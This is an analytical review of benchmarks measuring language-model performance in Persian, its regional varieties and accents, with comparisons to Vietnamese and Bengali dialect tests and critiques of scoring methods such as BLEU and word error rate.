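*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian* reports that Persian scores averaged 18.7% below English scores on comparable tasks. The researchers tested eleven open models, including Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on Persian datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, inference, reading comprehension and questions on school subjects. They give the 18.7% figure only in the discussion and conclusion, and they do not report English results, name the English tests or show how they calculated the figure.

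It is therefore unclear whether 18.7% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If a model scored 70% in English, a relative drop of 18.7% would put it at 56.9% in Persian, while a drop of 18.7 points would put it at 51.3%. There is also no indication that the Persian and English tests were parallel. Several of the datasets consist of text written in Persian, so a "comparable" English test would normally have different questions, which might be easier.

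A gap of 18.7 points is plausible for small open models, since Mistral 7B happened to score that much lower in Persian than in English on the medical questions. But Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.6 points and Gemma 3 27B only 3.7. The 18.7-point figure should not be quoted as a measurement, especially not for Persian in general.

Other numbers in the benchmark paper also conflict. Its tables give Gemma 2 an average of 0.61 with five worked examples in the prompt (*few-shot*) and 0.42 with none (*zero-shot*), but its conclusion gives 0.428 and 0.435. Each of the eleven models has the same score in biology as in chemistry, probably because someone copied a column.

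Gemma 2 averages 0.42 zero-shot and 0.61 few-shot, but the two averages cover different tasks, so the difference does not measure the benefit of examples. Only the zero-shot average includes school subjects and news summaries, and only the few-shot average includes writing text and code. Comparing scores on the tasks that appear in both would be fairer.

| Task | Gemma 2, no examples | Gemma 2, five examples | Average of 11 models, no examples | Average of 11 models, five examples |
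|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Entity recognition | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Examples barely helped with reading, but they raised the average for entity recognition ninefold. The discussion, however, gives that gain as 7.2%. Five examples cannot have taught the models to recognise Persian names, so the zero-shot instruction probably asked for the names without showing how to mark them, and the examples supplied the format. If so, the near-zero scores are mostly a result of the instruction and show little about the models' Persian.

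### Weak Persian, missing knowledge or a faulty test

The medical test has the same content in both languages, so the gap in scores mostly reflects how well a model reads Persian. Most Persian benchmarks have no English version. A low score on one could mean that the model is weak in Persian, that it knows little about Iran, or that the test is badly translated or set up.

In *MELAC*, Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models on 13 new Persian datasets and six translated from English. They grouped the results by subject, which helps separate language ability from knowledge. The language tests cover verb forms, proverbs, school literature and words that share a spelling. Three lawyers with doctorates wrote 300 questions on Iranian law, and clergy helped write 175 on Shia, Sunni and Zoroastrian rules. The common-sense questions, which include school science, are mostly translated.

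| Model | Persian language | Iranian law and religion | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 52.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 47.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.1% | 49.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 30.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.3% | 33.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 31.2% | 70.8% |

GPT-4.1 got 91% on common-sense questions in Persian but only 52.8% on law and religion, where no other model got above 50%. Its common-sense score shows that it can read Persian, so poor reading does not explain the gap. Missing knowledge is the most likely reason, but the law and religion questions may also be harder, since experts wrote them and an ordinary Iranian might struggle with them too. A matching test on another country's law, such as France's, would help to settle this. Llama 3.1 8B both reads Persian poorly and lacks knowledge, with 49.1% on the language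 tests and 31.2% on law and religion.

Poor translations would lower the common-sense scores. Farsi and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini find words that needed an Iranian equivalent, and three Iranians with advanced English reviewed the translations. The reviewers' agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). But adapting a question to Iran also changes it, so the difference between these scores and published English ones would not reflect language alone.

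The required answer format can affect scores as much as the translation does. On specialised knowledge in *MELAC*, GPT-4.1 scored 42.6% and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 50.5%, though nano is very unlikely to know more. One of the two specialised-knowledge tests consists of maths word problems, and the prompts steered models towards giving only the final answer, which may have hurt GPT-4.1 more. In the medical test, PersianLLaMA 13B scored 0% in both languages, almost certainly because it did not answer in the required form.

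*PARSE* (Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt, 2026) examines how the language of the instructions affects scores on Persian questions. GPT-4o wrote the 10,800 questions, and native speakers checked a tenth of them. Six open models seem to have answered the same questions with English and then with Persian instructions. On yes/no questions without worked examples, the instruction language changed the scores of Qwen 2.5 72B by at most 2 points. The scores of smaller models changed much more, in both directions. On one group of questions with negations, Persian instructions raised Mistral 24B's score from 73% to 93%, and on another they cut Llama 3 8B's score from 65% to 48%.

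*PerHalluEval* tests models' knowledge and reading separately. The first task uses about 3,800 Persian questions, with correct answers and false ones generated by three language models. Twelve models judged whether each answer was right, relying on their own knowledge. In the second task, they judged whether summaries were true or false, with the original article provided. Guessing would score 50% on both tasks.

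Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62% on the answers and 91% on the summaries, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 52% and 79%. Both models evidently read Persian well enough to check a summary against an article. Without an article, they had to rely on what they had learned in training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash detected only 43.4% of the invented answers. The developers also made these answers deliberately hard to detect by keeping the false answer that GPT-4o judged most convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 detected 81.3%, but it also rejected more than half of the correct answers.

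Small models did not always benefit from the article. Qwen 2.5 7B rejected 99.9% of the false summaries, but its overall score of 53% implies that it accepted only about 6% of the true ones.

The developers' "Persian vs. English" comparison is between specifically Iranian questions (38% of the total) and general ones. Both groups are in Persian, so the small difference between them is not evidence about the gap between languages. It also does not contradict the *MELAC* results on law and religion, because most models scored between the mid-40s and the low 60s on both groups, and when scores are that close to guessing, a lack of Iranian knowledge can lower them only a little.

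*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether seven open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters could use facts about Iranian customs as well as recall them. One of its 100 factual questions asks which fruit is a symbol of Yalda night, the winter solstice festival, and the answer is the pomegranate. In one of its 53 scenario questions, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, and the model has to work out that traditional medicine classes melon as a "cold" food.

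The seven models averaged 76.7% on the facts and 55.4% on the scenarios. Each scored 15 to 27 points lower on the scenarios, but they all answered the same 53 scenario questions, which may be harder. A different set of 53 could also have given a noticeably different result, since the margin of error for one model is about 13 points.

The remaining 162 questions come in pairs and give clearer evidence. Each pair tells two versions of a story, and the model has to judge whether the people in each acted according to tradition. In one pair, everyone either stands up when an elderly aunt comes in, as Iranian etiquette requires, or stays seated and greets her warmly. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of the correct behaviour but recognised only 31% of the violations. Qwen 2 7B did worse, at 84% and 19%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models that rejected violations more reliably than it accepted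 correct behaviour. Most of the models seem to approve plausible stories about Iranian customs whether or not the behaviour is correct, so a test made up only of correct behaviour would have greatly overrated them.

None of these three benchmarks also asks its questions in English. Asking about Iranian law in both languages would show whether a failure comes from language or knowledge, since a model that fails only in Persian probably has the knowledge but cannot use it in that language. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities in Low-Resource Contexts* (Heierli, Ganjineh and Gavagnin, 2025) reports weaker results in Persian for GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, along with answers that did not fit Iranian norms. Telling the models to take on a role reduced this mismatch only modestly.

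### Leading models and small open ones

By late 2025, the leading commercial models had nearly closed the gap between Persian and English on exam questions. Earlier models did worse in Persian. According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, Abaskohi and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's results by translating some Persian test items into English, which suggests that the model handled Persian less well. But on the doctoral exams, GPT-5 scored only 1.4 points higher in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian.

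A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real, so Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad also tested whether the gaps were small enough to count as equivalent. They set a limit of 5 points either way in advance and calculated a 90% confidence interval for each gap. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole interval fell within the limit, which rules out a larger gap on questions like these. For Grok 4, the interval reached 6 points in favour of English, so a moderate deficit in Persian remains possible.

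These questions test Persian only lightly, however, because much of their content was not in Persian. Equations were identical in the two versions, and 171 of the 433 questions depended on a figure. The researchers also ran the models through the search service Perplexity without switching off web access. The models could have looked up information, perhaps even the official answers, which would hide a difference in how well they read the two languages. The medical result for GPT-4.1 is in the same direction and comes from longer questions about patients, but imperfect translation may partly explain it.

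No one seems to have published parallel Persian and English scores for the leading models released in the second half of 2026. The gap on exam questions is unlikely to have returned, since earlier models had nearly closed it. It is unknown whether the newest models answer questions about Iranian law better than GPT-4.1 did.

There is no comparable evidence that small open models have caught up. In the medical test, the general-purpose open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that scored clearly above guessing in English scored 7 to 19 points lower in Persian, but newer versions have since replaced most of them. More recent tests of open models do not compare Persian with English. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (June 2026) reported that open models, including versions of Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek, agreed poorly with human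 judges when rating Persian stories, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them well. The task depends on taste as well as language, so the difference may not be specific to Persian.

*Gaokerena* (August 2026) presents a Persian medical model built on the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse. Its developers say it is the first Persian model of its size to reach the 36% pass mark on Iran's basic medical sciences exam. They compared it with Aya Expanse, PersianMind and Qwen 2.5, all older models, so a newer general-purpose model of the same size might also pass.

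## Benchmark comparisons between regional varieties

The exam questions in the last section were in standard Iranian Persian, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle Dari, Tajik or the regional speech of Iran. Two studies from March 2026 tested those varieties directly, and both reported very large differences in translation scores. A better-controlled test on Vietnamese dialects found much smaller differences. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built and scored their tests.

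### Iranian Persian, Dari and Tajik

Arnob and Mahi tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Bloomz, plus the Persian-tuned Gemma 3, on four tasks. Only translation into English covered all three national standards. The datasets for sentiment, inference and question answering were all Iranian, so those scores cannot show a regional gap.

All four Qwen and Bloomz models scored close to zero on Tajik. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.8 BLEU, 87% below its 6.2 on Iranian Persian, while Gemma scored 19.3 on Tajik. Across the whole translation task, Gemma averaged 23.3 and Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 4.6. If these averages are plain means of the three standards, Gemma averaged about 25 on the two Perso-Arabic ones, and its Tajik score was about a quarter lower. On the same assumption, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 6.8 on Dari, slightly above its Iranian Persian score. Loanwords in Dari, such as *pohantoon*, may cause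 errors on single words without lowering a model's score on whole passages.

It is unclear why Gemma did so much better, because it differed from the other models in three ways. It comes from another model family, it had extra training on Persian, and Arnob and Mahi ran it at 16-bit precision but rounded the other models' parameters to 4 bits to save memory. They did not test an unmodified Gemma 3. They suspect that Google's original training data included Cyrillic text, which would mean that the extra training on Persian was not the main reason.

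Results on larger models support that suspicion. For *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) wrote or translated six multiple-choice tests in Tajik, with 7,244 questions on school subjects, Tajik history, literature and grammar. Guessing would score 25%. Of the open model families they compared, unmodified Gemma 3 did best, scoring 50.4% at 12 billion parameters and 55.8% at 27 billion, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored only roughly 31%. A Gemma model that Liashkov and colleagues trained further on Tajik reached 63.8%. Larger models can evidently read a good deal of Tajik, but the questions have no Iranian Persian version, so the gap between the two standards remains unknown.

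Arnob and Mahi describe their Tajik result as a "script barrier". They could have measured how much of the loss is due to script by converting the Tajik sentences to Perso-Arabic script and having the models translate them again. If, for example, Qwen then scored 5.0, script would account for 4.2 of the 5.4 points it lost, and differences in vocabulary and phrasing for the other 1.2. *ParsTranslit*, published five months earlier, had already presented a compact converter that handles both modern news and centuries-old poetry. Conversion introduces errors, because Cyrillic has one letter for *s* where Perso-Arabic has three, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of script.

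The three standards may also not have been tested on comparable sentences. Arnob and Mahi pooled two translation datasets and drew 1,000 test items. FLORES-200 has the same sentences in all three standards, while Tatoeba has only Iranian Persian and is more than four times as large. If they drew in proportion to size, only about 180 items came from FLORES-200, or some 60 per standard, and most of the Iranian Persian items were different and probably easier sentences. That would exaggerate the gap. The instructions may have narrowed it, because they named Dari and Tajik in plain English but called Iranian Persian "pes", a language code that a small model may not recognise.

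*The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) avoids the sampling problem by presenting the same reading questions in 122 language variants, including Iranian Persian and Tajik. It also includes Bengali and Modern Standard Arabic in both their own scripts and Latin letters, and Tajik needs the same kind of pairing.

### Fourteen Iranic varieties

Jafari and colleagues covered far more varieties, with 100 sentences in each. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The translation and sentiment prompts named the variety, so the models did not have to identify it. The table gives BLEU on the 0-to-100 scale for translation and macro-F1 for sentiment. Only eight varieties have sentiment results, possibly because internet blackouts in Iran cut the researchers off from some of their annotators.

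| Variety | Kind | BLEU, GPT-4o | BLEU, GPT-4o-mini | Sentiment, GPT-4o | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khorasani | Persian, Iran | 36.4 | 42.0 | – | – |
| Pashto | Separate language | 26.7 | 24.6 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Shirazi | Persian, Iran | 20.8 | 19.0 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Yazdi | Persian, Iran | 20.7 | 15.6 | – | – |
| Esfahani | Persian, Iran | 14.8 | 16.0 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Tonekaboni | Separate language | 14.4 | 10.3 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
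| Kabuli | Persian, Afghanistan | 12.1 | 16.5 | – | – |
| Dezfuli | Separate language | 11.1 | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hazaragi | Persian, Afghanistan | 10.5 | 7.8 | – | – |
| Luri Bakhtiari | Separate language | 7.6 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Kalhori | Separate language | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Semnani | Separate language | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Zoroastrian Dari | Separate language | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.055 | 0.42 |

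GPT-4o averaged 23 on the four regional Persian varieties of Iran, 11 on the two from Afghanistan, and 8 on the separate languages other than Pashto. Pashto, an eastern Iranic language, is the least like Persian of all those tested, yet GPT-4o translated it better than Shirazi. Millions of people speak and write Pashto, so a model can learn it from Pashto texts without relying on its resemblance to Persian.

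Zoroastrian Dari came last, perhaps partly because of the script used in the test. Its community does not write the language, so the test presents it in Latin letters, while every other variety is in Perso-Arabic script.

Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model, but it scored up to 5.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Khorasani, Esfahani, Kabuli and Semnani, so a gap of that size between Shirazi and Esfahani could also be due to chance.

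The two Qwen 3 models' low scores probably reflect the form of their answers rather than their ability to translate. Neither scored above 1.0 on any variety, even Khorasani. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a smaller Qwen 3 model on Bengali dialects. That model scored 0.2 because 91.4% of its answers were in an unusable form, and its score rose to 27.5 when the prompt included worked examples. Averaging all eight models in the Iranic test would therefore make the regional varieties look harder than they are.

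#### The missing row for standard Persian

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models perform well on standard Persian but not on other Iranic varieties. Their tables do not support the claim about standard Persian, which has no translation or sentiment scores. It appears only in a test of whether models can identify a text's variety, and the scoring there is misleading. The results suggest that the researchers calculated macro-F1 separately for each variety. If a model labels 99 of 100 Persian sentences "Persian" and one "Pashto", the F1 scores are 0.995 for Persian and 0 for Pashto, so the macro-F1, which is their average, is 0.50. GPT-4o, which scored 0.50 on standard Persian, may therefore have identified it almost perfectly.

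The claim is still plausible for the separate languages, since a model that scores 36 on Khorasani and 5 on Semnani would presumably score at least 36 on standard Persian. The size of the gap is unknown for Khorasani and Shirazi, and for Khorasani it could be close to zero. The dataset already contains a standard Persian version of every sentence, so anyone with access to the models could add the missing standard Persian scores.

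#### How far the annotators agreed

Three native speakers of each variety labelled the sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Jafari and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Alpha is 1 minus a ratio: how often the annotators disagreed, divided by how often they would have disagreed if they had assigned the same labels at random. If they disagree on 30% of comparisons and chance would produce 60%, alpha is 0.5. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Only Tonekaboni reached that level, at 0.91, and Pashto had the lowest agreement, at 0.20.

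The sentences have the same meaning in every variety, so they should be about equally easy to label. The spread from 0.20 to 0.91 probably reflects the annotators, the translations or the procedure more than the varieties themselves. The Zoroastrian Dari annotators were not used to reading the Latin spelling, so the researchers read the sentences aloud to them.

Low agreement among annotators also makes the sentiment scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored highest on Pashto, at 0.68, but the Pashto annotators barely agreed with one another, and another group of speakers might well have chosen different labels. The translation scores do not depend on these labels, so they are better evidence of a gap.

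#### An earlier pilot

Kamaly's *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) is a pilot study of six Indo-Iranian languages. Its small test sets came from Quran translations, Wikipedia and existing parallel texts, and covered translation, factual questions and sentiment. It reports a large gap between Persian and the smaller languages Mazandarani, Gilaki and Ossetian. Common failures included invented facts and confusion between dialects.

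That result points in the same direction as the findings of Jafari and colleagues, but the pilot provides little evidence about the size of the gap. Three of the systems (mBERT, mT5-small and BLOOM-560M) were very small and already out of date in 2025. Mazandarani, Gilaki and Ossetian are separate languages, so the gap does not measure how well models handle regional Persian. Quran translations are also a poor test of ability, because many Persian versions are online and a model may have memorised them.

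### Matched questions in Vietnamese

VialectBench, the Vietnamese test in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, has the controls that the Persian tests lack. It uses 400 standard items, 100 for each of four tasks: emotion recognition, inference, answering questions from a passage, and multiple choice. Native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrote each item in their own variety, changing only the part that a user would type, such as the question, and leaving the passage and the correct answer alone.

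The developers also measured how unusual each rewrite looked to a small reference model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and divided the dialect figure by the standard one:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{e^{L_{\text{dialect}}}}{e^{L_{\text{standard}}}} = e^{L_{\text{dialect}} - L_{\text{standard}}}$$

A ratio of 2 means the loss per token is 0.69 higher in the dialect. The table shows these ratios beside the average drop in score for GPT-4o and nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

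| Region | Perplexity ratio | Average drop, all tasks (points) | Drop in answering from a passage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quang Binh to Hue (central) | 3.33 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh (central) | 2.73 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Thanh Hoa (central) | 1.91 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan (central) | 1.90 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| South | 1.49 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| North | 0.93 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points across the six regions, from about 62 on the standard Vietnamese originals. The drop was largest for the regions with the least familiar wording. Northern rewrites scored slightly higher than the originals, which makes sense because written standard Vietnamese is close to northern speech.

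An average drop also combines answers that changed in both directions. In the central regions, 6.5% of items went from right to wrong but the average score fell by only about 4 points, so some other items went from wrong to right. These figures give a margin of error of about 3 points for one model's gap in one region. GPT-4o lost only 1 point on average and at most 2 in any region, so its results are compatible with no gap.

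The test probably shows larger drops than users would notice, for two reasons. The developers used a dialect dictionary to pick items with many regional words, so the sentences are more strongly regional than ordinary messages. Reviewers also judged that 6.5% of the rewrites did not keep the original meaning and another 21.4% kept it only partly. If some of these rewrites remained in the final test, models lost points because the question had changed.

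### Nine dialects and two scripts in Bengali

Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, prepared 400 questions in standard Bengali and versions in nine dialects, which native speakers corrected. Nineteen open models answered every version. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each model's answer to the dialect question with its answer to the standard one and gave a score out of 10. Understanding the question counted for 3 points, factual accuracy for 2.5, completeness for 2, clarity for 1.5 and length for 1. People rechecked the cases where the judge reported low confidence.

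The average was 7.68 for Tangail, a dialect close to the standard, and 5.44 for Chittagong, which differs greatly from it. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 8.70 over the nine dialects, while the 120-billion-parameter version averaged 8.20. On Chittagong, the smaller model scored 8.32 and the larger one 5.12.

A score of 7.68 does not mean that models lost 23% of their ability, because a model asked the same standard question twice will often give different answers, and the judge might not give the second one 10 out of 10. Sami and colleagues report no such baseline, so the 2.2-point difference between Tangail and Chittagong is more informative than either score. The scale can also mislead because two equally wrong answers count as no loss, while an answer in the wrong script gets 0, however accurate it is. Mistral 7B's average of 2.26 may partly reflect answers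 in English.

Jawad and colleagues make the script comparison that is missing for Tajik. They collected 6,000 online sentences in five Bengali dialects and presented each in both Bengali script and Latin letters, which many Bengali speakers use online. Their main tables average the dialects with standard Bengali, so they do not show the regional gap, but they isolate the effect of script on translation into English.

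| Model | BLEU, Bengali script | BLEU, Latin letters | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 35% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.2 | 7.8 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the other models may be partly artificial. An earlier Gemini model drafted the English reference translations, and the annotators changed only 41% of the drafts, so wording that Gemini models tend to produce scores higher on BLEU. The comparison between scripts is more reliable because the scores for both use the same references.

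Rule-based conversion of the Latin text back to Bengali script did not recover the lost points. Latin spelling merges sounds that Bengali script distinguishes, such as long and short vowels, and a program cannot restore distinctions the writer left out. Tajik, by contrast, has a standardised Cyrillic spelling that shows more vowels than Perso-Arabic spelling does. A model's difficulty with Tajik script is therefore more likely to come from too little training on it than from missing information, and conversion could help Tajik more than it helped Bengali.

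### Why the gaps differ in size

Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 87% of its score on Tajik, and the ten Vietnamese models lost about 4.5% of theirs. Part of the contrast comes from BLEU. Suppose each word in a translation matches the human version with probability *q*, independently of the others. A run of *n* words then matches with probability *q* to the power *n*, and without a length penalty

$$\text{BLEU} \approx (q \cdot q^2 \cdot q^3 \cdot q^4)^{1/4} = q^{2.5}$$

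If the share of matching words, *q*, falls from 0.8 to 0.6, BLEU falls from 57 to 28, so losing a quarter of the matches roughly halves the score. Working backwards, Qwen's scores of 6.2 and 0.8 correspond to matching about 33% and 15% of the words, a loss of just over half, which is still severe. BLEU can also exaggerate differences between models. On Shirazi, GPT-4o's BLEU was nearly twice that of Gemma 3 12B (20.8 against 10.9), but their BERTScores, which compare meanings instead of exact words, were almost equal at 0.46 and 0.45.

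Multiple-choice accuracy understates the drop in performance because models guess some answers correctly, as they did in the Iranian medical exam. In some tasks, the Vietnamese models could also use a passage in the standard language, whereas a model translating Semnani has only the Semnani sentence.

In every study, models do worse on varieties further from the standard. The Vietnamese perplexity ratios show this pattern, and Jawad and colleagues found that models completely mistranslated 27.4% of the Bengali sentences whose vocabulary was furthest from the standard, compared with 13.4% of those closest to it. Kantharuban and colleagues likewise found a strong link between shared vocabulary and translation quality across languages. The Iranic test covers a much wider range than the Vietnamese one, from Persian varieties to separate languages, so its results should vary more.

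Gaps also depend on the model. On the speech of Quang Binh to Hue, Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.4 points and GPT-4o lost 2. Models can differ even more across languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate text through other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American languages with little text, where the next-best model scored 43.7. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the strongest model in either of the two Persian-related studies from March 2026, and no one seems to have published regional Persian scores for the leading models of late 2026. Their gaps are probably smaller, though only the Vietnamese and Bengali results support that.

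Very weak models can have small gaps because they fail at the task in every variety. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored exactly 33% on Vietnamese inference in the standard variety and in all six dialects, which is what a model gets on a three-label task by always giving the same answer. Including it in the average understates how much Vietnamese dialects lower the scores of models that can do the task.

A small test makes extreme results more likely, and researchers tend to quote the extremes. A small test does not, however, systematically widen a gap. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in each of 13 varieties, and each variety were tested on a separate sample of 100 sentences, chance alone would put about 17 points between the highest and lowest scores. Using the same sentences in every variety, as Jafari and colleagues did, removes some of this noise. Chance cannot explain a fall from 36 to 5 BLEU, but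 it could easily change the order of the varieties in the middle of their table.

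## Speech recognition tests on regional accents

The tests in the last section used written text, and Persian spelling doesn't show much of the regional variation in speech. People in Kabul say *shir* for "milk" and *shēr* for "lion", while Tehranis pronounce both as *shir*. Both cities use the same Perso-Arabic spelling for the two words, so the text gives no clue to the writer's region, though Tajik Cyrillic spells them differently. A speech recogniser, which converts recordings to text, has to turn all these pronunciations into the right letters.

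Regional speech is also harder to score, because somebody has to decide how to write it down. Sedghiyeh, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRB*, print the transcript of a film clip in a southern Iranian accent: *mo nemikhāstom maskhare-bāzi darbiyārom, mo nemidunestom kiye in marde* ("I didn't want to clown around, I didn't know who this man was"). A Tehrani would say *man* instead of *mo* for "I" and end the three verbs in *-am* instead of *-om*. If a recogniser wrote the Tehrani forms, the meaning would be the same, but five of the nine words would differ from the transcript, giving a word error rate of 56%. Three of the five differ only in a short-vowel mark, so deleting such marks before scoring would lower the rate to 22%.

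### Read sentences against broadcasts

Sameti and colleagues built their accent dataset, PDID (October 2025), from more than 200 hours of local television, radio and online video. After cutting the recordings at silences and discarding poor ones, they had about 23 hours of training speech in seven accents. They kept three more accents, Tajiki, Shirazi and Balochi, for testing only.

| Training accent | Clips | Hours | Average clip |
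|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 7,632 | 10.9 | 5 seconds |
| Lori | 2,220 | 4.0 | 6 seconds |
| Yazdi | 1,114 | 2.4 | 8 seconds |
| Isfahani | 996 | 2.2 | 8 seconds |
| Mashhadi | 379 | 1.5 | 14 seconds |
| Southern | 147 | 1.1 | 27 seconds |
| Kurdish | 125 | 1.0 | 29 seconds |

The fine-tuned Whisper medium made different kinds of errors on standard Persian and accented speech. Its word error rates, given earlier, were 30.7% on standard Persian and 70.4% on accented speech. Its *character error rates*, which apply the same calculation to characters instead of words, were 8.9% and 42.5%. On standard speech, many of the wrong words have only one wrong letter or a misplaced space. Such small differences can greatly raise the word error rate in Persian. Sedghiyeh and colleagues give a transcript of a six-word religious phrase that differs from the reference only in its spacing and one silent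 letter, and its word error rate is 100%. The character error rate on accented speech is too high for most of those errors to be spacing.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing read sentences with broadcasts and online video. *Neyshekar* (Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much. Whisper small, fine-tuned on 32 hours of Common Voice, had a word error rate of 31.2% on Common Voice's own test and 51.6% on 344 public clips from PSRB, whose sources include films, podcasts and news. That 20-point increase is about half the gap in PDID and comes from changing the kind of recording, although some of the PSRB clips may also be accented. The increase was much smaller for Whisper large-v3 without fine-tuning, from 31.1% to 37.4%.

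The way researchers split a recording also affects the score. *Segmentation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested Whisper on 10 hours of Persian YouTube audio. On podcasts, splitting at the transcript's timestamps gave a 33% lower average error than splitting at silences, but on entertainment videos, splitting at silences worked slightly better. Common Voice clips don't need splitting because each one is a single sentence.

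### Masking the accent

Sameti and colleagues also tried to make Whisper less sensitive to accent. Their method works on the *spectrogram*, an image of sound with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and brightness showing loudness. Whisper receives speech as a spectrogram of 80 frequency bands by 3,000 time steps.

They first trained a small image classifier to identify the accent from the spectrogram. They then used Grad-CAM, which finds the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. Grad-CAM weights each pattern in the classifier's last image-processing layer by how strongly it affected the score for the chosen accent, then adds up the weighted patterns to produce a heat map. They scaled the heat map from 0 to 1.

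The researchers then blanked out the high-scoring areas. They left every point with a score of 0.3 or less unchanged and blanked every point with a score of 0.7 or more. In between, they blanked points at random, about 2.5% of those below 0.5 and about 80% of those above it. Finally, they fine-tuned Whisper on the original recordings and the partly blanked copies, so that it had to learn to transcribe speech with fewer accent cues.

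| Model and training | Word error rate, standard | Word error rate, accented |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper base, Common Voice | 62.2% | 97.2% |
| Whisper base, random masking | 61.5% | 92.8% |
| Whisper base, accent masking | 61.9% | 88.8% |
| Whisper medium, Common Voice | 30.7% | 70.4% |
| Whisper medium, accent masking | 31.1% | 67.5% |

The gains are small. For Whisper medium, the gap between standard and accented speech shrank from 39.7 points to 36.4. The smaller model improved by 8.4 points on accented speech, but 4.4 of those points could be gained with SpecAugment, a common technique that blanks random bands of the spectrogram. The medium model has no such comparison, so little of its 2.9-point gain may have come from targeting the accent.

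The extra training data could also account for some of the improvement. Sameti and colleagues describe training on accented clips and masked copies of them, whereas the comparison model was trained only on Common Voice. A fairer test would include a third model fine-tuned on the accented clips without masking.

The classifier also probably learned more than accents. It was right 95% of the time on Persian but 74.6% on English, and the Persian clips differed in ways unrelated to accent. Kurdish clips average 29 seconds and northern ones 5, so the northern clips are mostly blank in a grid with a fixed width of 30 seconds. The classifier could have separated the two by the blank space, or by the sound of a particular station's microphones. In that case, masking would have removed those cues and left much of the accent in place.

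Sameti and colleagues report that the method worked especially well on accents absent from training, but they give a separate score for such accents only for English. They pool the Persian results into one figure, so Shirazi and Tajiki have no scores of their own.

### Ten recognisers on twelve accents

PSRB, published in May 2025, does have a score for each accent. It contains 3,372 clips, or 10.4 hours of speech from 756 speakers, and its labels cover accent, age, formality, noise and the number of people talking. Sedghiyeh and colleagues ran ten recognisers on it and scored the accents with a gentler version of the word error rate:

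$$\text{weighted word error rate} = \frac{\sum_i n_i c_i + I + D}{N}$$

*N* is the number of words spoken, *I* the number of words inserted and *D* the number left out. For each stretch of wrongly transcribed words, *n* is its length in words and *c* is the share of its characters that are wrong. A word with one wrong letter out of five adds only 0.2 errors. This weighting suits regional speech, where the local and standard forms of a word often differ by a letter.

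| Accent | Whisper large-v3 | Faster-Whisper large-v3 | Google Chirp 2 | Avanegar | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| Dari | 20.8% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 25.4% |
| Turkish | 23.6% | 23.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 26.9% |
| Kermani | 30.6% | 27.8% | 17.8% | 19.2% | 32.0% |
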